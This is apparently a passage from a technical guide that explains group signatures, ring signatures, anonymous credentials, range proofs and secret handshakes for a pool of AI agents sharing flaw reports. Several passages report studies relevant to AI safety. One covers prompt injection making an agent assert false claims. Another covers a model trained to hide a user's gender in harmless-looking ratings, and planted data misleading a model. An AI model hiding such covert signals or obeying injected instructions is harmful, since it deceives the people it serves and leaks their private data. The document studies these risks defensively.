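*Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) defines traceability to mean that no member can make a valid signature that the opener can't trace. Non-frameability means that nobody can make a signature that traces to an honest member who didn't sign. The scheme above doesn't protect B from the issuer, who picked B's key and could sign with it. Boneh and colleagues therefore sketch a version in which B contributes its own secret number during the join step, so the issuer never knows the whole key.

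An opener could also lie about which member signed. *Foundations of Fully Dynamic Group Signatures* (Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues, 2016) requires the opener to give a proof, which anyone can check, that it named the right member. It also requires that nobody can make a signature that traces to two different members. Otherwise the culprit could shift the blame, or two members could both claim the reward for one report.

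### Removing a member from the group

Boneh and colleagues remove a member by publishing that member's key. If the issuer expels C, whose pair is (9, 6), everyone replaces the base number 2 with C's *W*, which is 9. B can update its own key without help by dividing 9 by its old *W* of 3 and raising the result to the power 1/(4 − 6), where 4 is B's *x* and 6 is C's. That exponent is 5 modulo 11, so B's new *W* is 3⁵, which leaves 13. As required, 13⁷ leaves 9. C can't update its key this way because it would have to divide by 6 − 6, which is zero.

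The update has to reach all verifiers at the same time. Once C's key is public, anyone can sign with it, and any verifier still using the old group key will accept the signature. Other schemes send a list of removed members only to the verifiers, who check each signature against it. Members then don't have to update their keys, but Bootle and colleagues note that these schemes relax some of the security requirements.

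Bootle and colleagues also found a weakness in several schemes in which the manager regularly publishes a list of removed members. Each signature belongs to a period, and the signer proves that it was not on the list for that period. An agent that joined the pool in September was not on June's list either, so it could sign a message as if it had been a member in June. It could then claim an early discovery, or cast suspicion on the agents that were members at the time. The remedy is to make signers prove that they were active members in that period.

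### Ring signatures

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced ring signatures, which have no manager. The signer picks any set of public keys that includes its own and proves that the holder of one of them signed. The other holders don't have to agree, and *Ring Signatures* (Bender, Katz and Morselli, 2005) points out that they don't need to know of one another.

A simple ring signature, different from the original, combines a real Schnorr proof for the signer's key with invented proofs for the other keys. Suppose B, with private key 7 and public key 13, wants to sign for the ring of B and C. C's public key is 8, and B doesn't know C's private key.

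1. B invents C's half. It picks *s* = 8 and *e* = 2 and finds that *K* = 4 fits, because 2⁸ and 4 · 8² both leave 3.
2. B starts its own half honestly, with the random number 4 and *K* = 2⁴ = 16.
3. B hashes the two *K* values together with the message. Say the hash is 10. The rule is that the two challenges must add up to the hash. C's challenge is already 2, so B's has to be 8.
4. B can only answer this challenge with its private key. The answer is *s* = 4 + 8 · 7 = 60, which is 5 modulo 11.

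A verifier checks both halves and the sum of the challenges. C could have produced the same kind of signature by inventing B's half, so the verifier can't tell which of them signed. The method also works for larger rings, but in this version the signature grows with each key added.

If the pool publishes its members' keys, B can sign as "one of the forty members". The verifier has to check that all forty keys belong to members, since any of the holders may have signed. To expel C, the pool removes C's key from the list, and verifiers reject new rings that contain it.

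No one can open a ring signature to reveal its signer, and this can hurt the pool. A member could break its promise and publish an unpatched flaw, with a ring signature to prove that the report comes from inside the pool, and remain unidentified.

### A hidden place on a public list

An agent can also prove that its key is on a list without naming any of the keys. Suppose the pool has eight members. Each picks a long random secret and gives the operator the secret's hash. The operator hashes these eight hashes in pairs to get four new hashes, then repeats the process to get two, then one. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. To show that its own hash is in the tree, B gives A the three hashes that were combined with it on the way up, and A recomputes the root. For a pool of a million members, B would need to supply only twenty hashes.

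In this plain form, B's own hash identifies it. To stay anonymous, B instead gives a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know a secret whose hash leads to this root", without revealing the secret, its hash or the path. The proof shows only that somebody knows a member's secret, which the member may have shared with someone else.

Members could also abuse their anonymity, for instance by voting several times on whether to expel C. To prevent this, B attaches a tag to its vote. The tag is a hash of B's secret and the name of the occasion, such as "vote on C", and B proves that it computed the tag from the same secret. If B votes again, the tag will be identical, and the operator can discard the repeat without learning who sent it. B's tag for the next vote will look unrelated to this one.

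A stricter version reveals the secret of an agent that breaks the limit. Reusing a random number in Schnorr signatures exposes the signer's secret, and this version makes that a penalty by requiring B to use a number that depends only on its secret and the occasion. B can safely send one message per occasion, but if it sends two different ones, anyone can compute its secret, and so identify and expel it.

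Tags also help with a conflict between anonymity and cooperation. If B is perfectly anonymous, it has no reputation to lose, because no one can tell whether they have dealt with it before. If the "occasion" is A's name, B has the same tag whenever it deals with A and a different tag with everyone else. If B cheats A, A can refuse to deal with that tag again. A can't warn other members by tag alone, because they know B by other tags.

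| | Group signature | Ring signature | Hidden place in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who admits members** | the issuer | nobody, since the signer picks the ring | whoever publishes the root |
| **Who can unmask them** | the opener | nobody | nobody, though tags expose repeated use |
| **How to remove one** | change the group key or publish a revocation list | reject rings that contain its key | publish a new root without it |

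For the pool, group signatures are the natural choice if members must be held accountable for false reports. The other two methods are better if members fear the operator. With the tree, the operator can still cheat by giving B a root that nobody else uses and recognising B by it, so members should accept only roots that everyone can see. All three methods hide B only among the other members, so they protect B poorly in a pool of three.

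### Anonymous credentials

Proving membership is often not enough. A may also want to know that B has permission to read browser reports and that this permission is still valid. An anonymous credential lets B prove such statements without identifying itself.

Chaum laid the foundation in the 1980s with blind signatures, in which an issuer signs a value without seeing it. For example, suppose the issuer has an RSA key with private exponent 7 and public exponent 3, and all results are taken modulo 33. B wants a signature on 5, so it picks the random number 2, multiplies 5 by 2³, and sends the result, 7. The issuer signs it by computing 7⁷, which gives 28. B divides 28 by its random number to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ gives 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise 5 and 14 later.

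If B shows such a token twice, verifiers can connect the two visits. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya solved this in the early 2000s with signatures that the holder can prove it has without showing them. B makes a fresh zero-knowledge proof each time.

BBS signatures, which take their name from Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, apply this idea to credentials with many entries. A membership key in the group scheme was a pair (*W*, *x*) such that *W* raised to the power γ + *x* gave a fixed base number *g*. A BBS credential adds the entries *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on as exponents of further public base numbers:

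*W*^(γ + *x*) = *g* · *h*₁^*m*₁ · *h*₂^*m*₂ · *h*₃^*m*₃

In the pool, *m*₁ could be a secret of B's, *m*₂ its permission and *m*₃ the expiry date. The credential then works as follows:

1. **Blind issuance.** B sends the operator *h*₁^*m*₁ and a proof that it knows *m*₁. The operator adds the permission and the date and computes *W*, without learning B's secret.
2. **Selective disclosure.** B tells A its permission. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows the other entries and a pair (*W*, *x*) that satisfies the equation.
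3. **Unlinkable showing.** B never sends *W* itself, only a version raised to a new random power. Two showings therefore have nothing in common except the entries that B chose to reveal, even if A and the operator compare their records.

The revealed entries can still identify B. Xie, Song and Cai (2025) warn in *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* that facts that identify nobody on their own may identify one holder when combined. "Reads browser reports", "based in Norway" and "joined in March" may together fit only one member. B can reveal less by proving that the expiry date is in the future without giving the date.

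The issuer's public key can be just as revealing. If B's credential comes from a hospital association, A learns what kind of company B works for. Xie and colleagues' scheme lets the holder choose a set of issuers and prove that one of them signed the credential, much as a ring signature hides the signer. A should agree only if it trusts every issuer in the set, because the least careful one may have issued the credential.

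### Selective disclosure without anonymity

Many credentials with selective disclosure don't make their holders anonymous. In the SD-JWT format, the issuer hashes each entry with a different salt and signs the list of hashes. To prove its permission, B reveals that entry and its salt, and A checks that their hash is on the signed list. The other entries stay hidden, like the message in a salted hash commitment. But B has to show the same list and signature every time, so any two verifiers can recognise B by comparing what they received.

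The issuer can give B several copies of the credential with different salts, and B can use each one once. Verifiers then can't link the copies by comparing them, but the issuer can help them do so if it keeps a record of the copies. SD-JWT suits agents that want a reputation, because being recognisable is no drawback for them and the scheme needs only hashes and ordinary signatures. BBS credentials use more complicated mathematics, but they are the better choice when an agent has a reason to hide its pattern of activity, as B does when its requests reveal which software its principal uses.

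### Revoking a credential that nobody can recognise

An issuer normally revokes a credential by publishing its serial number. If B never shows its credential's serial number, A can't check whether the credential has been revoked. The simplest remedy is to give credentials a short lifetime. Members then have to fetch new ones often, and an expelled member keeps its access until its current one expires.

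Xie and colleagues have the holder prove that its credential is not on the list of revoked credentials. The issuer publishes the hashes of all revoked credentials in sorted order. Suppose the list contains 120, 450 and 780, and B's credential has the hash 600. B proves in zero knowledge that its hash lies between two neighbouring entries, here 450 and 780, so it can't be on the list. A learns neither B's hash nor which two entries it lies between. According to Xie and colleagues, B can complete a whole presentation, including this proof, within a second.

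Xie and colleagues describe a serious flaw in an earlier scheme that used a similar interval. The issuer signed the two ends of an interval of valid credentials, and the holder proved that its number lay between them. If the issuer later revoked the credential, the holder could keep using the old signed ends, because nothing in the proof showed how old they were. With any such method, A has to insist on a proof against the current list.

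### Proving that a number is below a limit

An agent may also have to prove something about a number that no issuer has put into a credential. Suppose the pool lets no member hold more than 10 unfixed reports at a time. B holds 7, and A wants to check the limit before it sends another. B has published a Pedersen commitment to its number:

*C* = 7*G* + *rH*

A knows the limit of 10 but not the 7. Because Pedersen commitments can be added and subtracted, A can compute

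10*G* − *C* = 3*G* − *rH*.

This is a commitment to 3, the difference between the limit and B's number. A can compute it without knowing that the difference is 3. B now only has to prove that the sealed difference is not negative.

To do this, B writes the difference in binary with, say, four digits, so 3 becomes 0011. B commits to each digit separately and proves that each is 0 or 1. A commitment to 0 is a multiple of *H*, and a commitment to 1 is a multiple of *H* once A subtracts *G*. B therefore has to show that it knows the factor in one of these two cases without revealing which, and a ring signature with two keys does this. A then multiplies the four commitments by 8, 4, 2 and 1, adds the results, and checks that the sum equals the commitment to the difference.

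If B held 12 reports, the difference would be −2. In a group of size *q*, −2 is the same as *q* − 2, a number with about 77 digits, which is too large to write in four binary digits. B also has to give the same kind of proof for *C*. Otherwise it could commit to −5 reports, and the difference of 15 would pass.

Proofs that treat every digit separately are long. Bulletproofs, a newer technique, prove the same statement with far less data, because doubling the number of digits adds only 64 bytes to the proof.

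### A gateway for proofs between agents

When one agent needs to know whether another's number meets a condition, the other agent today usually sends the number or asserts that it has checked it. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, argues that the assertion is worthless if an attacker has planted instructions in the agent's input, since the attacker can make the agent claim anything. He built a gateway, released in August 2026, through which agents send proofs instead of numbers. In his example, a trading agent must show a risk agent that a client's order is at most $10 million. The order is for $7.35 million, but the risk agent learns only that it is within the limit.

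The people responsible for policy sign each rule, such as the $10 million limit, and put it in a register, so an agent can't replace it with a looser one. When the trading agent wants to place the order, the gateway sends it a fresh random number. A program next to the client data then makes the commitment and the proof. The gateway checks the proof against the signed rule and records the result in a log. Each log entry contains a hash based on the previous entry, so later changes are detectable. No language model takes part in these checks.

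The proof's challenge depends on the fresh number, the order, the version of the rule and the identities of both agents, so nobody can reuse the proof for another order. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* gives a similar list and explains what goes wrong if a designer leaves something out. Without the agent's identity, for example, another agent could use the proof, and without the request, a proof for a harmless action could authorise a harmful one. The paper's prototype doesn't yet tie the proof to the circumstances of the request, such as the level of risk.

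The two common protocols for agents, A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP, which agents use to call tools), have no place for such proofs. Gopalakrishna defined an attachment that works with both. If the attachment is missing, the gateway refuses the order.

On one ordinary processor core, a Bulletproof for a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 milliseconds to check, and was 608 bytes long. The digit-by-digit method took about 750 milliseconds to make a proof and about the same to check it, and the proof was 28.3 kilobytes long. Gopalakrishna's abstract gives the Bulletproof figures for the whole check of the limit, but his detailed measurements give them for a single range, and the check needs two. The whole check therefore probably takes somewhat more time and data, though still little enough for agents that exchange messages in real time.

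Gopalakrishna also ran eleven adversarial experiments on his own system, using attacks he chose himself. He altered proofs, replayed them with another random number or another version of the rule, tried to register unsigned rules, and edited the log. He also made 2,000 attempts to forge a proof for a "digit" with the value 2. The gateway rejected or detected everything it should have, and nineteen further checks over MCP and A2A passed. He notes that the forgery attempts only test the implementation, and that the security rests on the mathematical proofs behind the methods.

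Anyone who watches the traffic can still see which rule an agent invokes and how often. For example, a burst of checks on the order limit suggests heavy trading. The method also needs rules that a designer can turn into arithmetic, such as "at most 10 unfixed reports" rather than "handles reports responsibly".

### When the sealed number is false

The main limit of all such proofs is that they concern the number in the commitment, which may not be the true one. If B holds 12 reports, it can't prove that 12 is at most 10, but it can commit to 7 instead and give a valid proof that 7 is at most 10. Gopalakrishna considers this gap a greater obstacle than the resources the proofs require.

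To close it, somebody other than B has to vouch for the number. He thinks it's best for the system that holds the records to make and sign the commitment. In the pool, the operator's server records how many reports it has sent to B and how many of them still have no fix, so it could sign a commitment to that count. B would then prove things about a number it didn't choose. If the record system can't make commitments and proofs itself, it can give B the number with a signature that covers the commitment. Either way, A relies on the records, which won't include reports that B got outside the pool.

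Gopalakrishna's other proposal uses remote attestation, a signed hardware report of which program is running in a protected area of a processor. The report includes a hash of the commitment, and the proof's challenge includes a hash of the report, so nobody can swap in a different commitment or report. A can then check that an approved program made the commitment. He has tested this only with a mock attestation authority. The test shows that the steps work together, but the setup provides no security because anyone can work out the mock authority's secret key.

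Even with real hardware, the report would show which program made the commitment but not what data the program received, so the computer around the protected area could feed it a false count. To prevent this, the program needs an encrypted connection to the record system that ends inside the protected area. The surrounding computer could then delay the data but not change it. Gopalakrishna specifies such a connection but hasn't measured it.

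### Credentials from a language model

*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such connections. A language model reads the data, which lets the system certify things that are hard to express in arithmetic. The holder lets a program running in protected hardware access an account, such as a bank account or a mailbox. The program fetches the data over an ordinary encrypted connection, so the provider doesn't have to cooperate or even know. The model answers a fixed question about the data, and the program signs the answer, the question and the names of the sources. A verifier sees these but not the data.

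In the paper's main example, a shopper's purchase history shows how much they know about a type of product. In the pool, B's principal could let the model read its correspondence with software vendors and certify that the principal has a long record of waiting for fixes before publishing. A would then have to trust the hardware, the mail provider and the model's judgement. In the prototype, A would also have to trust Google, whose cloud service signs the attestation and whose build service links the running program to its published code.

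Authentic data can still mislead the model, because the holder can influence what goes into the account. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this by having a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rate people's knowledge of electronics on a ten-point scale from their real Amazon purchase histories. No rating is objectively right, so they measured error against the ratings of three leading models. Without an attack, the small model was off by 0.45 points on average. When an attacker added purchases worth up to $20 to a history that averaged $550, the error rose to 1.24 points, and with $100 it reached 1.75. Breckenridge and colleagues regard these as lower bounds because their attack was simple, but they also expect larger models to be harder to mislead.

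A verifier that supplies the model can cheat too, by training it to hide a private fact in a harmless-looking answer. For example, the rating could end in 0 for women and in 5 for men. In the experiments, ratings ran from 0 to 100 and could move by at most 5 points, so that they still looked plausible. The verifier then inferred the shopper's gender correctly in only 55 to 65% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. When the model could answer freely, the verifier was right in 97 to 100% of cases. A credential that includes a written explanation would give the verifier much more room to hide information, and small leaks add up if the holder obtains many credentials from the same data. The most reliable defence is to remove irrelevant facts before the model sees the data.

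Breckenridge and colleagues also apply the method to secret program code. A company submits its code to the protected model, which checks it for certain properties. The credential contains the model's findings and a hash of the code, which a customer later compares with the hash in the running service's own attestation. In a small demonstration, the model checked a web server's code and found a password-like key written into it and a flaw that would let attackers manipulate the server's database. The researchers have not yet tested how easily a company could write code that deceives the model.

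## How can two members recognise each other without revealing themselves to outsiders?

A and B meet on a public marketplace for agents, and neither knows that the other belongs to the pool. They would exchange reports if they knew, but members keep their membership secret because an agent that holds details of unpatched flaws is worth attacking. Each agent shows its membership credential only to members, so each waits for the other to go first, and neither learns that the other is a member.

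*Oblivious Signature-Based Envelope* (Li, Du and Boneh, 2003) describes a deadlock between two people who both have top-secret clearance but will show it only to others who have it. This deadlock arises in automated trust negotiation, in which two programs take turns revealing credentials, starting with the least sensitive, until each has seen enough to trust the other. When each side's condition depended on the other's being met first, the protocols of the time reported failure, even though both sides qualified.

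### Proofs that everyone can check

A group signature doesn't break the deadlock, because anyone with the group's public key can check it. If B opens the conversation with one, a stranger can't learn B's name but does learn that B is a member, which is what B wanted to hide. Ring signatures and anonymous credentials have the same drawback. A signer can restrict who can check a signature by building the checkers' public keys into it, but it has to know those keys beforehand, and neither agent yet knows whether the other is a member.

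A secret key shared by all members partly solves the problem. A and B can test each other with it, and outsiders learn nothing. But if somebody leaks the key, there is no way to tell from it who did, and the operator has to replace everyone's key whenever a member leaves. Members could also use the shared key to encrypt ordinary membership certificates before exchanging them, but the recipient could then decrypt a certificate and show it to outsiders as proof of the sender's membership.

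### A handshake that only members can complete

Balfanz, Durfee and colleagues, in *Secret Handshakes from Pairing-Based Key Agreements* (2003), gave each member a secret of its own instead. Their scheme uses a pairing, an operation that takes two points on a suitable elliptic curve and returns a number. Factors in front of the points become exponents of the result:

*ê*(*aP*, *bQ*) = *ê*(*P*, *Q*)^(*ab*)

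A factor can therefore move from one point to the other without changing the result. The pool's operator picks a secret number *s* and creates random pseudonyms for each member. It hashes each pseudonym *id* to a point *H*(*id*) and gives the member the secret point *sH*(*id*). The member can't work out *s* from these points, because that would require solving a discrete logarithm.

When A and B meet, each pairs its own secret point with the hash of the other's pseudonym. A computes *ê*(*sH*(*id*_A), *H*(*id*_B)) and B computes *ê*(*H*(*id*_A), *sH*(*id*_B)). Both equal *ê*(*H*(*id*_A), *H*(*id*_B))^*s*, so both agents have the same number, *K*, without having sent it. The handshake lets them find out whether they agree:

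1. A sends its pseudonym and a fresh random number.
2. B computes *K*. It replies with its own pseudonym, its own random number, and a check value, which is the hash of *K*, both pseudonyms, both random numbers and the digit 0.
3. A computes *K* and the same hash. If the hash matches B's check value, A sends a second check value, made in the same way but with the digit 1, and B checks it.

If both checks succeed, the agents hash the same items with the digit 2 to get a key for the rest of their conversation. Without the digits, the two check values would be identical, and an outsider could pass as a member by sending B's own value back to it.

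A toy pairing can reuse the small numbers from Schnorr's protocol. Let every point be a multiple of *P*, with the multiples counted modulo 11, and let the pairing of *aP* and *bP* be 2^(*ab*) modulo 23. (On a real curve, nobody could work out the multiples from the points.) The operator's secret is 3. A's pseudonym hashes to 2*P*, so its secret point is 6*P*. B's hashes to 5*P*, so its secret point is 15*P*, which is 4*P*. A pairs 6*P* with 5*P* and gets 2³⁰, which equals 2⁸, or 3, modulo 23. B pairs 2*P* with 4*P* and also gets 2⁸. The check values match, so each agent knows that the other holds a credential from the pool's operator. Neither learns the other's name, because only the operator knows which member received which pseudonym.

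### When a stranger tries it

D, which doesn't belong to the pool, approaches B with a pseudonym that hashes to 7*P*. B takes the greater risk here because it has to send its check value before D has proved anything. B pairs 7*P* with its secret point 4*P*, gets 2²⁸, which reduces to 18, and sends a hash of 18. To recognise that hash, D would have to compute 18 itself, which requires the secret point 3 · 7*P* that only the operator can make. Without that point, the check value looks like a random string to D.

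If D belongs to another group whose manager has the secret 9, D's secret point is 63*P*, or 8*P*. Pairing it with B's 5*P* gives 2⁴⁰, which leaves 13, so the hashes don't match. D learns that B didn't use a credential from D's own group, but not whether B used one from the pool or from somewhere else.

A real member can also exploit the order of the messages. After the second message, A knows whether B belongs to the pool. If A then ends the exchange, B never learns whether A belongs to it.

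| Who approaches B | What it learns about B | What B learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| **A, a member, which finishes** | B is a member | A is a member |
| **A, a member, which stops after message 2** | B is a member | it did not prove membership |
| **D, an outsider** | nothing about the pool | it did not prove membership |

One party has to send the last message in any exchange, and in the handshake that party can stop early, after learning that the other is a member but before confirming its own membership. Balfanz and colleagues accept this because only a member can learn anything this way.

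The operator can also build a role into each secret point by hashing the pseudonym together with a word such as "auditor". A then hashes B's pseudonym with the role it wants B to have, and the numbers match only if B has that role. Balfanz and colleagues give the example of a driver stopped by someone claiming to be a police officer. The driver's licence works only in a handshake with a real officer, so an impostor can't check it, even with a valid driver's licence of his own.

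### How much the handshake guarantees

The paper defines its two main guarantees as games. For impostor resistance, the attacker may talk to anyone and steal the secrets of any agents outside the target group, and it wins if it completes a handshake with a member. For detection resistance, the attacker picks a target, and a referee flips a coin to choose whether the attacker talks to the target or to a simulator that sends random strings of the right length. The attacker wins if it correctly identifies which one it talked to. An attacker without any member's secrets has a negligible chance of winning the first game and can do little better than guess in the second.

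Both guarantees rest on the assumption that nobody can compute *ê*(*P*, *P*)^(*abc*) from *P*, *aP*, *bP* and *cP* when *a*, *b* and *c* are random. If D's pseudonym hashes to *aP*, B's hashes to *cP*, and the operator's secret is *b*, *ê*(*P*, *P*)^(*abc*) is exactly the number D needs. The proof also treats the hash functions as perfectly random.

Members who combine their secrets can't perform anyone else's handshake, and this is the main reason the scheme needs a pairing. In a simpler design, the group would have one secret number *g*, and each member would get a private exponent *x* and the value *g*^*x*, modulo a product of two large primes. A member acting alone couldn't find *g*, because they would have to take an *x*-th root. But two members with the exponents 3 and 5 could compute (*g*³)² / *g*⁵ = *g*. They could then recognise and impersonate every member without being traced.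 In the pairing scheme, an impostor has to use a pseudonym that the operator issued, so the operator can look up whose credential it was.

B can't use a record of the handshake to convince outsiders that A is a member, because B can compute *K* by itself and so could have written both sides of the conversation. This protects A if someone later breaks into B's systems, but it also leaves an arbitrator with no evidence from the handshake. Members who want enforceable promises have to sign them once the channel is open, and a signed promise may reveal the membership that the handshake concealed.

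Unlike an outsider, the operator knows *s*, so it can compute *K* for any two pseudonyms it sees, and from *K* the key to the conversation that follows. A thief who records the traffic and later steals either agent's secret point can also compute the key. A and B can protect their conversation from both by running a fresh key exchange inside the channel and deleting its secrets afterwards, as long as the operator only listens.

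### Pseudonyms, expulsion and onlookers

An eavesdropper who sees the same pseudonym twice knows that the same agent was involved both times. The operator therefore issues each member a stock of pseudonyms, one for each handshake. To expel C, it adds C's pseudonyms to a list and tells all members to break off any handshake that uses a listed pseudonym. If C had 1,000, the list grows by 1,000 entries, and a member that misses the update will still accept C. Balfanz and colleagues also allow members to reuse a single pseudonym, which keeps the list short but lets an eavesdropper link a member's handshakes.

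Alternatively, the operator can include the date in the hash. B then hashes A's pseudonym with today's date, so a secret point from last week gives the wrong number. The operator gives C no new points and can publish everyone else's in encrypted form, so members don't have to log in to collect them.

All of this assumes that no attacker holds a valid credential. If an attacker gets even one, for example through a careless admission, detection resistance fails, because the attacker can offer handshakes to every agent on the marketplace and identify each member that answers. An automated attacker can do this in a few hours at most. The operator can trace the credential if someone gives it a record of the handshakes, but only after the attacker has identified those members.

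Onlookers can't tell from the messages whether a handshake succeeded, but two agents that keep talking afterwards probably recognised each other. And if the pool is the only group that uses handshakes, starting one reveals that an agent is a member. The scheme therefore protects its users best when many groups use it. Balfanz and colleagues built it into TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, in the hope that handshakes would become routine. In 2003 their unoptimised Java program took 2.2 seconds per handshake at a strength comparable to 1024-bit RSA, and adding one message to the exchange would have roughly halved that time. Pairings are far faster to compute on current hardware, though that key size is no longer considered safe.

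The handshake was designed for people and their devices, such as air marshals at an airport or dissidents in a police state. Two more precautions would make sense for AI agents. Copies of one agent that run side by side need separate stocks of pseudonyms, or two of them may use the same one. An agent built on a language model should also complete the handshake before its model mentions the pool, because the handshake hides only what passes through it. The agent can still reveal its membership in conversation, for instance by asking a stranger whether it has any browser reports to share.

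### Envelopes that only a member can open

Li and colleagues break the deadlock in another way, which works with existing credentials. The issuer's signature is often the only secret part of a credential. Anyone could write the rest, so B can send A the text of its credential without proving anything. A then puts its own complete credential into an *oblivious signature-based envelope*, a ciphertext that B can open only if it has the issuer's signature on that text. If B is a member, it can open the envelope and see that A is a member too, while an outsider learns nothing from it. A can't tell whether B could open the envelope, so B's membership stays hidden until B decides to reply.

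Sending the text must not reveal that B is a member either. If only members sent it, sending it would nearly prove membership, so agents without the credential have to send the same text, even though they can't open the reply. This takes a program almost no work, but it requires outsiders to cooperate. The handshake reveals less here, because its pseudonyms don't mention the pool.

Many credentials carry RSA signatures. The version for these can use the same numbers as the earlier blind-signature example, with private exponent 7, public exponent 3, and arithmetic modulo 33. Suppose B's text hashes to 5. The operator's signature is then 5⁷ mod 33, which is 14.

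1. B hides the signature by multiplying it by a random power of 5. It picks the exponent 2 and sends 14 · 5², which leaves 20.
2. A cubes this number, which turns the signature back into 5, and divides by 5. The result is 16, which is 5⁶.
3. A picks the random number 4. It sends B the number 5¹², which leaves 25, and encrypts its credential with a key derived from 16⁴, which leaves 31.
4. B raises 25 to its own exponent, 2, and also gets 31. It can now decrypt A's credential.

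Without the signature, B could send only a power of 5, such as 5⁹. But 5⁹ also leaves a remainder of 20, so A sees nothing unusual and continues as before. At realistic sizes, the two cases are so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help A distinguish them. B needs 5⁴ to compute the key but has only 5¹², so it would have to take a cube root. Li and colleagues prove that opening the envelope this way is as hard as forging the operator's signature, if the hash that produces the key behaves like a random function.

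A second version needs only one message after B has sent its text. It uses *identity-based encryption*, in which any text can serve as a public key and an authority can compute the matching private key. In the recommended system, the private key for a text *M* is *sH*(*M*). This is the same kind of secret point that members use in the handshake, and it is also the operator's signature on *M*. Let the operator again have the secret 3 and publish 3*P*, and let B's text hash to 5*P*, so that its signature is 4*P*. A picks the random number 2 and sends 2*P*. To derive the encryption key, A pairs 5*P* with 3*P* and raises the result to the power 2. This gives 2³⁰, which leaves a remainder of 3. B pairs 4*P* with 2*P* and gets the same 3. B sends nothing in this step, so A cannot tell from it whether B has the signature.

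Both versions assume a secure connection. The text names B's public key, and A has to check that the agent at the other end used that key to set up the connection. Otherwise D could present B's text as its own and pass the envelope on to B.

Once B has opened the envelope, it can stop without replying, just as A can in the handshake. Li and colleagues regard their scheme as weaker than a fair exchange for this reason, but the scheme needs no third party once the operator has signed the credentials. Two agents can use it to build a simple secret handshake if each sends the other a random number in an envelope and they derive a key from both numbers.

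### Asking for more than membership

*Hidden credentials*, a closely related idea, use identity-based encryption to let A combine membership with other conditions. If B must be a member and must have passed a security audit, A encrypts its message for the text about membership and then encrypts the result for the text about the audit, so B needs both signatures to read it. If either condition is enough, A encrypts the message key twice, once for each text, and B can use whichever copy it can open. A doesn't have to state the conditions, because B can try each credential it has. If none works, B learns neither the message nor exactly what A was looking for, although the number of layers and copies may give it a hint.

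*Secret Handshakes with Dynamic and Fuzzy Matching* (Ateniese, Blanton and Kirsch, 2007) describes a handshake in which each agent chooses the group and role the other must have, so a member of the pool could recognise a member of a sister pool for hardware flaws. Members can reuse one credential without becoming recognisable, so they don't need a stock of pseudonyms. An earlier scheme also had reusable credentials, but it hid a member only among a limited number of others whose keys that member picked. The 2007 scheme's security proofs don't assume that hash functions are perfectly random. When the researchers built the scheme into IPsec, a protocol that encrypts internet traffic, it added little overhead.

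Creating a group only requires choosing a name, but one drawback is that issuing credentials requires the same master secret for every group. If two groups each had a manager with that secret, either manager could issue itself a credential for the other group. The scheme therefore suits groups that trust a common issuer.

In the fuzzy version, A lists several attributes and accepts B if it has enough of them, say three out of four. The protocol for comparing their lists is secure if an agent tries to learn more from what it sees, but not if it breaks the protocol's rules. Ateniese and colleagues argue that cheating could spoil the authentication that both sides want. That is plausible for two members who hope to cooperate, but less convincing for an agent that wants to find out what A requires and doesn't care whether the handshake succeeds. For such cases, the researchers suggest replacing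 the comparison protocol with a stronger one.

### More than two members at once

When five agents confirm in a joint session that a flaw is real, all five may pass as members even though one company is running three of them. *Self-distinction* lets each participant tell that the others are all different members, without learning who they are. Tsudik and Xu introduced this property in the mid-2000s, together with a modular scheme for handshakes among any number of participants. *Quantum-resistant secret handshakes with dynamic joining, leaving, and banishment* (2025), by Blazy, Conchon and colleagues, re-examines that scheme and proposes a new one.

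In the older scheme, the participants first agree on a fresh key and combine it with a secret that the manager sends to all current members. Each participant uses the combined key to compute a keyed checksum, which the others can verify only if they have the same group secret. If every checksum is correct, each participant encrypts the combined key for the manager and uses that key to encrypt its group signature. If any checksum is wrong, the participants send random data instead, so that onlookers can't tell whether the checksums were correct.

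Blazy and colleagues find several flaws:

- The scheme reuses one key for too many purposes. It is both a message that the participants encrypt and the key that encrypts their signatures, and it later protects their conversation. Standard assumptions don't cover this circle, so the security proof fails.
- The requirements for the first step are too weak. A protocol in which every participant announces its group's name in plain text would satisfy them.
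- A participant can encrypt a wrong key for the manager, and the others can't detect it. One honest participant is enough for the manager to recover the right key, but if they all cheat, it can trace nobody.
- Whenever anyone joins or leaves, the manager has to send new keys to all members.

The first of these is a gap in a proof and doesn't by itself make an attack possible. The cheating on keys is a practical attack. The paper contradicts itself on self-distinction. According to the introduction, the older scheme doesn't guarantee this property, but the comparison table lists one of the scheme's two variants as having it.

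The new scheme replaces the group signature with a tag that only members can verify. In one version, the tag contains a hash-like function of the member's secret and the session's identifier. Like the tags that expose a second vote, it gives away a member that enters the same session twice but doesn't link its different sessions. A session then runs as follows:

1. The participants agree on a key without identifying themselves. Each contributes a fresh random number, and together these numbers identify the session.
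2. Each participant combines the key with a random number that the manager has sent to current members, and derives separate keys for separate purposes.
3. Each sends an encrypted tag. The others check that it comes from a member and that no two tags match.
4. Each proves that it did not make any of the tags on the list of banned members. The participants pad these proofs to a fixed length, because otherwise the length would reveal how long the list is, and so perhaps which group they belong to.
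5. Each makes a second tag that covers the whole session, so nobody can later place an innocent member in it.

If a check fails at any point, a participant sends random data for the remaining steps.

Self-distinction only shows that participants hold different credentials. If the company with three agents obtained three memberships, its agents can pass as three members, so the pool's operator must still ensure that each company is admitted only once. Self-distinction also weakens privacy, because someone who steals a member's secret can recompute its tags for earlier sessions and recognise the member in any session whose tags the thief has seen.

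Blazy and colleagues also change how a group expels a cheat. In the older scheme, the manager unmasks everyone who took part in the session. In theirs, a participant reports the offending tag, and the manager sends it to all members, who must each prove that they didn't make it. The culprit can't, and the innocent participants remain anonymous. The manager also expels any member that doesn't answer, since the culprit could otherwise avoid expulsion by staying silent. A pool of AI agents would need a long deadline, or an agent that was offline would lose its membership.

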